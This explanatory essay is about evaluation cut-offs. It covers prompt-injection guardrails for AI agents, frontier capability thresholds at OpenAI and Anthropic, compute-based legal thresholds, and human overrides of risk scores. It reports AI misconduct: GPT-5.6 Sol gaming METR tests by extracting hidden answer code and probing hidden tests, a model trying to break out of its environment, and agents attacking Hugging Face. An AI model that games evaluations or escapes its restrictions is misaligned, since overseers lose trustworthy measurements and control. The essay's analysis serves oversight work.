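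The researchers built the 24 sets for the comparison, so their percentages don't measure how often guardrails fail in practice. They also had to rebuild the influence score from a published description because its developers had not released the code. But the argument about ordering applies to any score that ranks some permitted actions as more suspicious than forbidden ones.

AgentWatcher, a more elaborate guardrail, applies written rules to the most influential text. When the outside text agreed with the user, it flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text contained a conflicting instruction, it flagged all 48 actions. In a separate test on 200 tasks, turning AgentWatcher on reduced the attack success rate from 16% to 0%, but also reduced the agent's task completion rate from 60% to 28%.

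The guardrail AttriGuard works out what the agent would do if outside text had less control over it. An action that exactly matches this passes automatically, and most others go to a review. The review blocked 85% of the unauthorised actions it received and 66% of the authorised ones, which suggests it could partly tell them apart. But 57.5% of the unauthorised actions had already passed automatically, compared with 29.2% of the authorised ones. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 36% of unauthorised actions and 47% of authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Testing only the review would therefore make AttriGuard look much better than it was.

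An agent can try something else after a block, so the overall blocking rate doesn't determine the final outcome. Ahad and colleagues ran agents on 14 tasks, five times each, with a conflicting instruction in the outside text. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of the 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. It also blocked nine authorised actions, and in all nine cases the agent failed to achieve the authorised result.

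## Capability thresholds for frontier AI models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, apply the same kind of rule to the models themselves. A developer identifies a harm it fears, such as someone with little training making a biological weapon, and describes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the model would make that harm much more likely. Because it can't let people try to build weapons, it measures the ability indirectly with an evaluation, such as a written test on laboratory problems, and sets a cut-off on the result. Reaching the cut-off triggers an action, such as stronger safeguards, a delay or a legal duty.

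An evaluation can wrongly hold back a harmless model or allow a dangerous one to be released without enough protection. A benefits office can learn how often it makes each kind of mistake by checking thousands of old claims. A developer can't easily do the same, because it tests only a handful of models a year and the second mistake would be proved by an event it hopes never happens. Developers therefore often have staff judge from many kinds of evidence whether a model has reached the threshold, instead of using a cut-off score on the evaluation.

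### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. The company commits not to release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

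The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, concedes that one could call the two lowest levels non-functional but argues that they helped people compare models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the revision counts a capability as relevant only if it meets five criteria, including that the danger is measurable. Requiring measurability is practical, but a serious danger that nobody knows how to test for may get no threshold.

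In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having reached a capability level before it is sure that the model has. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use other tools, as High capability in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it took the same approach in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

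A precaution of this kind lowers the probability of danger at which the company acts. To minimize expected harm, a company that considers missing a dangerous model 99 times as bad as restricting a harmless one should act at a probability of 1%. OpenAI doesn't give a probability, so outsiders can't work out what ratio its precautions imply. The decision also depends on how good the tests are, because crude tests can rule out very little.

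OpenAI took precautions with GPT-6 Astra 25 days before it firmly designated the model Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, so a false alarm would have used a lot of extra compute. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, the company designated Astra its first Critical model.

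OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the test material before, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

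These tests measure something close to the capability in the Critical definition, but they start from known flaws, while the definition concerns unknown ones. Experts therefore also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

Somebody then had to decide whether this evidence supported a claim about "many" systems. The inference is reasonable because security researchers study browsers and operating systems closely. But the definition sets no minimum number of systems, so two careful people could interpret the same results differently.

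OpenAI released Astra even though it had reached the Critical threshold. The company's Preparedness Framework allows this once safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced the risk. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't state what rates would have ruled out release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, had already objected that the framework doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

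### How a scoring rule can decide the result

OpenAI also has a Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. One relevant measurement is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

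METR (2026) gave the test to GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs:

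| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

How testers count cheating can determine whether a task falls within a model's 50% time horizon. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solving it honestly twice, failing three times and cheating five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the testers discard those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the 70% figure would put the task within the horizon.

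If a regulator required extra safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would not need them under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, but would need them if cheating runs were counted as successes or discarded. The standard rule measures how well the model does the work it was given, but may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes by any means. This is a weaker measure of research ability, though it may matter more to someone worried about a model breaking out of its restrictions. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

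METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold for self-improvement, because other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Some of this evidence was private. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, although METR reports that OpenAI's review didn't change any of METR's conclusions.

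### Anthropic's thresholds and the twofold speed-up

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could help with novel weapons capable of far more damage. In the June 2026 system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Tests can inform that decision, but staff have to judge how much help, to whom and with what kind of weapon, is enough to cross the threshold.

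Anthropic's threshold for AI research is closer to a numerical cut-off. The company asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. To estimate the change in pace, researchers combine benchmark results into an index and compare how fast it rises in two periods. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, progress would have sped up by a factor of 1.9.

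METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) obtained that ratio from Anthropic's real data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

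If AI caused 80% of the increase, it raised the pace to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72 times the earlier one, which is less than double. Applying the same share to the ends of the interval gives 1.4 and 2.44. The data are therefore compatible with being well below the threshold or clearly above it. Several choices also move the estimate:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
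| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, after adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, after including other companies' models | 1.4 |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, is the source of the two system-card figures. It also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who reads the assessment and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She could be right if the current pace is higher than the one-year average, which is possible because AI's contribution has been growing. But her conclusion also depends on how long a speed-up must last to be "sustained", and on how AI's contribution is separated from that of better ideas and more staff.

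Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger by comparison. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in messier work. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

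Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that the redacted details could help competitors speed up too. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promises a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy. His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about a threshold that sounds simple to calculate.

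### Compute as a legal cut-off

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a cruder measure, the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. They count it in floating-point operations, basic arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications. A common approximation for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. One with 70 billion parameters and the same training text needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴.

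The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities", and the developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold for the same duties, and it can change the threshold.

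In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act uses the same threshold, counting later fine-tuning, to determine which companies have duties. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework with their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so these companies decide what counts as dangerous. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice.

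Compute appealed to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins, so a duty can apply before the model exists. Outsiders can also check it against records of chips and spending. A compute threshold spares universities and small firms, because training above these levels costs a great deal. A capability test has none of these advantages, as the dispute over how to score GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates.

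Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed out that smaller models often outperform older, larger ones because developers keep improving their data and training methods. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which doesn't add to its training compute. She concluded that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and recommended thresholds that move with the field and account for other measures of risk.

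Suppose that improved methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. An ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about 6 × 10²³ after four years, far below the European threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips will let more developers train ordinary models above it. If the threshold stays fixed, it will miss more capable models and flag more ordinary ones.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use training compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination. They acknowledged that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and said it shouldn't determine which safeguards a model needs.

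This answers much of Hooker's criticism about false alarms, because a harmless model above the line has to go through some tests and paperwork but needn't face heavy restrictions. It deals less well with misses, because a filter has to catch nearly every dangerous model and regulators may never examine the ones it lets through. The Commission's power to designate smaller models could correct this, just as random checks of unflagged claims would correct a fraud rule, but only if someone tests the smaller models.

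### A proposed limit on prediction error

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity describes how badly a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm is

−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next and n is the number of tokens. Lower values mean better predictions.

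On OpenAI's main test data, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't pass until they can understand and monitor models well enough.

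If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these values correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means) of about 37% for GPT-3.5, 47% for the mathematical model and 50% for the next window. The last two are close, so different test data could easily put a model on the other side of a limit. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different data and that perplexity doesn't measure any task people care about. Step-by-step reasoning can also make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.

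*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who is unsure that perplexity is the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone. This is because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently, which a compute threshold doesn't capture. Perplexity would reflect at least the efficiency gains that improve prediction. A perplexity threshold could also limit dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which a list of specific capabilities can't do.

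But Pachocki admits that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. A limit of 0.70 would therefore rest on extrapolation rather than evidence of danger at that point. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommended a first shared threshold without giving a number. It proposed requiring developers to show they can monitor their models before going further, and accepted that interpreting such standards would require some judgement.

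### What would validate a capability threshold

Validating a cut-off requires measuring the consequences of using it and stating how bad its errors would be. Researchers cannot measure how many catastrophes a threshold prevents, but they can check whether models that pass an evaluation help people do the dangerous work it tests for. The most direct way is to give one group a model, withhold it from another and compare their results.

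In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without language models. The group without models could still use the internet. The tasks were harmless but together resembled a procedure for producing a virus. Of the novices with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

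Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a large effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from cutting the chance of success by nearly four-fifths to almost tripling it. To reliably detect a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had.

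People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, which hints at a benefit. In growing cells, for example, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of people without models, though chance could explain that difference too. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence about whether they helped a little.

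The trial is also relevant to OpenAI's decision the same summer to treat ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology as a precaution. The result doesn't prove that this was a false alarm, because OpenAI had claimed only that it couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices, and the trial was too small to rule that out either. The trial also didn't test people with scientific training, who might find a model's advice more useful because they already have the practical skills.

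Developers have since released much more capable models, so the result can't show that current ones are safe. It can still reveal errors that written tests miss, since a model may answer questions about a procedure correctly while the person following its advice contaminates the cells or misreads a result. Newer models may be better at spotting such mistakes, for example from photographs, but finding out requires another trial.

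To validate a cut-off on a quick test, researchers would need to run both the test and the laboratory trial on several models, then find the score at which volunteers begin to do noticeably better. The sample size is the number of models, not the number of questions or volunteers. Even if a cut-off classified five models correctly, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 45%, by the same calculation as for the police searches with no false matches. Each trial also takes months, by which time newer models may have replaced those it tested.

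### Commitments made in advance

One argument for writing thresholds down early is that a company can think more clearly before it has a valuable model waiting for release. After that, staff who have worked on the model for months have reasons to discount evidence of danger. A written threshold makes that evidence harder to dismiss and helps outsiders notice if the company changes its mind. OpenAI credits its framework with guiding its response to Astra, and the company did accept delays while it strengthened its safeguards.

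Fixed thresholds become outdated, however. ExploitBench couldn't measure any improvement beyond Astra's perfect score, and METR's tasks were too short to measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably if cheating counted as success. A company that had promised years earlier to act at a certain score on such a test might now be restricting harmless models or ignoring dangerous ones. It would have good reason to revise the promise, but an outsider might struggle to tell whether it was doing so for that reason or for convenience.

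Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies on regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

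Anthropic said its capability thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Models had come close to them, but the available tests couldn't show whether they had crossed. It also argued that one company couldn't meet some of the strictest requirements alone, and that governments had been slow to act. It added that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

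The biology trial and METR's two assessments show that test results can be ambiguous, but this doesn't justify dropping the pause. When tests were inconclusive, Anthropic could have treated a model as dangerous until better evidence arrived, as OpenAI did with Astra. The case for the change therefore depends mainly on competition. It is strong if a rival would quickly build the same model with weaker safeguards, but much weaker if a pause would persuade others to follow. The new condition also leaves Anthropic, which wants to continue development, to judge what counts as a "significant lead".

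Companies have since slowed down without a fixed threshold requiring them to. OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back to meet its safety standards. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the delay and Anthropic may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

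These decisions to delay weaken the claim that companies will slow down only if an earlier promise forces them to. But outsiders couldn't have predicted the delays and can't tell what evidence would end them. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and argues that this is why developers need shared standards.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and limits on self-improvement, and that blocks models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would make it harder for the companies it covered to use competition as an excuse, but lawmakers would still have to define the thresholds.

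One proposal, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily started with 14 days. An inspector could check the waiting period fairly easily from dated records, but would first have to decide which models are "significantly more capable".

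## Whether an explicit definition constrains or conceals judgement

Lawmakers could define "significantly more capable" as, for instance, scoring ten points more than the previous model on a named index of benchmarks. Two inspectors would then agree about which AI models have to wait. But choosing the index and the ten points would itself take judgement, and inspectors who followed the definition would have no reason to ask whether it covered the models that matter. The definition would leave less to the inspectors' judgement, but it might also hide the judgement that went into writing it.

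### When the test is the definition

The American physicist Percy Bridgman took the idea of defining things by procedures to its extreme. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he wrote that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", such as the steps for measuring a length. This view became known as operationalism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports that it initially had many advocates among working physicists.

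Bridgman drew on Einstein's special theory of relativity. Physicists had assumed, without checking, that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't. Einstein asked how anyone would find out, for example by exchanging light signals, and showed that observers moving relative to each other would get different answers. Another encyclopedia article, *Operationalism*, says the programme aimed to rid science of terms that nobody could define by an experimental procedure. It is still useful to ask what an official would do to find out whether a claim is "high-risk".

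The main objection to defining a concept by the procedure that measures it is that nobody can then ask whether the procedure measures the right thing. If "high-risk claim" means only a claim that the benefits office's model scores at 5% or higher, the model's classifications can't be wrong, even if every claim that scores that high is honest. The office couldn't improve its measurement either, because a new model would measure a different concept. Bridgman accepted this kind of consequence when he held that length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are strictly two concepts. That makes it hard to explain why anyone should expect the two to agree.

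Psychologists and other social scientists who studied only observable behaviour also adopted operationalism. Suppe (1998), in *Bridgman, Percy William (1882–1961)*, describes their version as transformed beyond Bridgman's recognition. Bridgman increasingly distanced himself from them.

A milder version of the idea still holds despite the objection. The legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood settles who is over the limit, and a driver can't argue that it means something else. But it doesn't settle whether drivers just above it are dangerous. Because "dangerous" doesn't mean "over the limit", crash records can answer that question.

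### Construct validity

In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed an alternative in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Psychologists wanted to measure qualities such as anxiety, but no single procedure was obviously correct. Cronbach and Meehl suggested treating such a quality as a construct, whose meaning comes partly from a theory of how it relates to other things. They called these relationships a nomological network.

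The theory lets researchers check the test. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, scores should rise before an examination and be higher among patients treated for anxiety, and they shouldn't depend mainly on how well people read. When a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the study may be badly designed. Unlike Bridgman's definition, this approach allows for the possibility that the procedure is wrong. It also gives someone who likes the test an excuse for each failure, so several unrelated failed predictions are much stronger evidence against the test than one.

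Jacobs and Wallach (2021) apply these ideas to algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness*. They treat the "risk" of a defendant or the "quality" of a teacher as a construct that a system infers from data, and they divide construct validity into seven parts. For a fraud score, these would lead to questions such as:

- Face validity: does the score look plausible to experienced investigators?
- Content validity: does it cover everything that makes a claim fraudulent, and nothing else?
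- Convergent validity: does it agree with other good measures of fraud?
- Discriminant validity: does it differ from measures of other things, such as poverty or poor English?
- Predictive validity: does it predict related outcomes that the developer didn't use to build it?
- Hypothesis validity: does it behave as reasonable theories of fraud would lead people to expect?
- Consequential validity: what happens to claimants and the office when officials use it?

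MiDAS, Michigan's automatic fraud system, would have failed on content, because it couldn't determine intent. Nobody needed error rates to see that.

Jacobs and Wallach also note that some constructs are contested. Two people can agree on every fact about a hiring system and still disagree about whether it is fair, because they have different theories of fairness. Measurement can't resolve this disagreement, though it can show which theory a developer has adopted.

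### Who weighs the cost of a mistake

A valid score still needs a cut-off. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists also have to set a threshold whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he thought we should demand much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

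Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, and the cost formula makes it precise. If wrongly declaring the drug safe is 999 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, nobody should declare it safe unless it is at least 99.9% likely to be safe. If passing a bad batch of buckles is only four times as bad as scrapping a good one, an 80% probability that the batch is good is enough to pass it.

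Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. This is useful because one claim may matter to many decisions, and no single standard of acceptance would suit them all. A 99% chance that a vaccine is free of live virus might be good enough for cattle but far too low for children.

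Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%. Jeffrey thought that someone can have a degree of confidence without accepting a claim about it, much as they can be hungry without first concluding that they are. Jeffrey seems right about confidence, but a published figure also depends on many choices about data and methods, and somebody had to decide that those were good enough.

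Jeffrey's reply applies to a model that only gives a doctor a probability of cancer, but not to a system like MiDAS, which sent demands for money. A system that acts must have a cut-off by the time it runs. Its developer can still keep to Jeffrey's division of labour during design by leaving the cut-off blank until the buyer supplies a cost ratio.

Even a system that only informs people may have made part of the decision. If a sepsis alarm doesn't sound below 10%, a nurse can judge how to respond to a patient at 12%, but not to one at 9%, whose score never appears.

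Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), pointing out that scientists also risk error when they choose methods and describe their evidence, before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example is research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Over more than a decade, three groups of pathologists examined liver slides from the same rat experiment and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours raises the risk of unnecessary regulation but lowers the risk that people will be harmed. Any probability calculated from the counts therefore depends on how the pathologists classified those slides.

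AI developers make similar choices when they label training and test data. Dutta and colleagues counted more than twice as many sepsis cases under one definition as under another. A pathologist could answer Douglas by reporting doubtful slides separately and letting the reader decide how to classify them. That is sensible for a few dozen slides, but a developer with a million records can't pass every doubtful one to the user. It is more practical to publish the labelling rules and report how much the results change under a different rule.

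### Rules against discretion

Even if judgement is unavoidable, as the argument so far suggests, psychologists have a lot of evidence that leaving cases to individual judgement often works no better than a rule. Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in all but one. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that a formula can beat experts even if it gives every factor the same weight, provided somebody has chosen sensible factors. A review of 136 studies by Grove and colleagues (2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and that experts were substantially more accurate in only a small minority of studies.

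One reason to use an explicit formula is that people are inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases separately. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. If two quotes averaged £10,000, a difference that large would make one £7,250 and the other £12,750. A formula would give every customer with the same details the same price.

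Rules can also make a decision easier to examine. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that a manager who rejects an applicant may not know the real reason. With an algorithm, investigators can inspect the training data and the outcome it predicts, and change an applicant's details to see whether the result changes. They can also calculate what an employer would gain or lose on one goal by giving more weight to another. Kleinberg and colleagues say that, for this to work, the law must require organisations to keep these records and let investigators see them.

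In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials whom outsiders distrust favour rules because they need something that looks impersonal, while officials with secure authority can rely openly on their judgement. He calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which used cost-benefit analysis to justify dams and other water projects.

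The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers often change a policy while translating it into code, without the public notice or debate that a policy change would normally need. For example, programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. An official or claimant who saw only the computer's answer might assume that it came from the legislature.

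A defender of rules can reply that investigators could count Colorado's mistakes because the mistakes were in the code. Nobody could make such a list for several hundred caseworkers, who may not notice their own habits. This is a good argument for code over unrecorded discretion, but being able to inspect the code helps claimants only if someone who can read it looks for mistakes before the system refuses their claims.

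The critics can also point out that researchers compared formulas and experts on how well they predicted recorded outcomes, which may be poor proxies for what matters. Re-arrest, for example, is a poor proxy for crime, so a formula could predict re-arrest better than a judge does and still be worse at predicting crime.

Inconsistent judgement is unfair between applicants, but it gives some people a second chance. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject her is about 0.03%. If all five use the same rule, the chance is 20%.

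Porter's history supports both sides. Railways, power companies and rival government agencies attacked the engineers' figures, which pushed the Corps towards uniform methods. The engineers could stretch a calculation while only they performed it, but had less freedom once opponents could redo it. An engineer who cited only long experience would have given opponents nothing to recalculate. So a rule that outsiders can check restricts the people who use it, even if they adopted it to protect themselves.

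### What people do when they can override a score

Meehl accepted that people sometimes have relevant information that a formula leaves out. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. But Meehl worried that experts would see such exceptions far too often. Many public bodies now compromise by giving staff a score and letting them depart from it.

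In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Release without a cash payment became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, but judges could decide otherwise if they gave a reason. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases and found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased.

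Judges also used their freedom unevenly. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The default was the same for everyone, so someone who read only the law would have missed this difference.

Overrides could still be worthwhile if judges were spotting rare, decisive facts that the algorithm missed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this with bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. An average over all judges would hide this difference, so an owner who wants useful overrides has to measure each person's separately.

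Child-welfare screening is a more favourable case. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible abuse or neglect see a risk score from 1 to 20 before deciding whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault fed the model wrong information about some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

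"Wrong" here means different from what the same model would have produced with the right data. The study is therefore good evidence that staff weren't blindly following the displayed scores, but it doesn't show that their decisions kept children safer. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later looked at four years of the county's decisions. Following the model alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. Staff reduced the gap to 9%, partly by considering the family's whole situation. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much danger the children faced, which investigation rates don't measure.

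The Kentucky judges and the Pennsylvania call screeners had different training, information and incentives, so their results can't show whether people in general improve on scores. Researchers could study both groups because the authorities had recorded both the score and the final decision. Without that record, nobody could have known that the judges were gradually returning to their old habits.

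### OpenAI's rule for telling the police about users

OpenAI has a written standard for deciding when to report a ChatGPT user to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post from April, describes how the process works:

1. Automated systems flag accounts or conversations that may involve violence.
2. Trained staff read each flagged case in context. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on.
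3. Investigators assess the more serious cases using what OpenAI calls "structured criteria".
4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems detected an account, which staff then reviewed. The company banned the account for breaking its usage policy but didn't contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", as its vice president of global policy wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). The following February, the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself.

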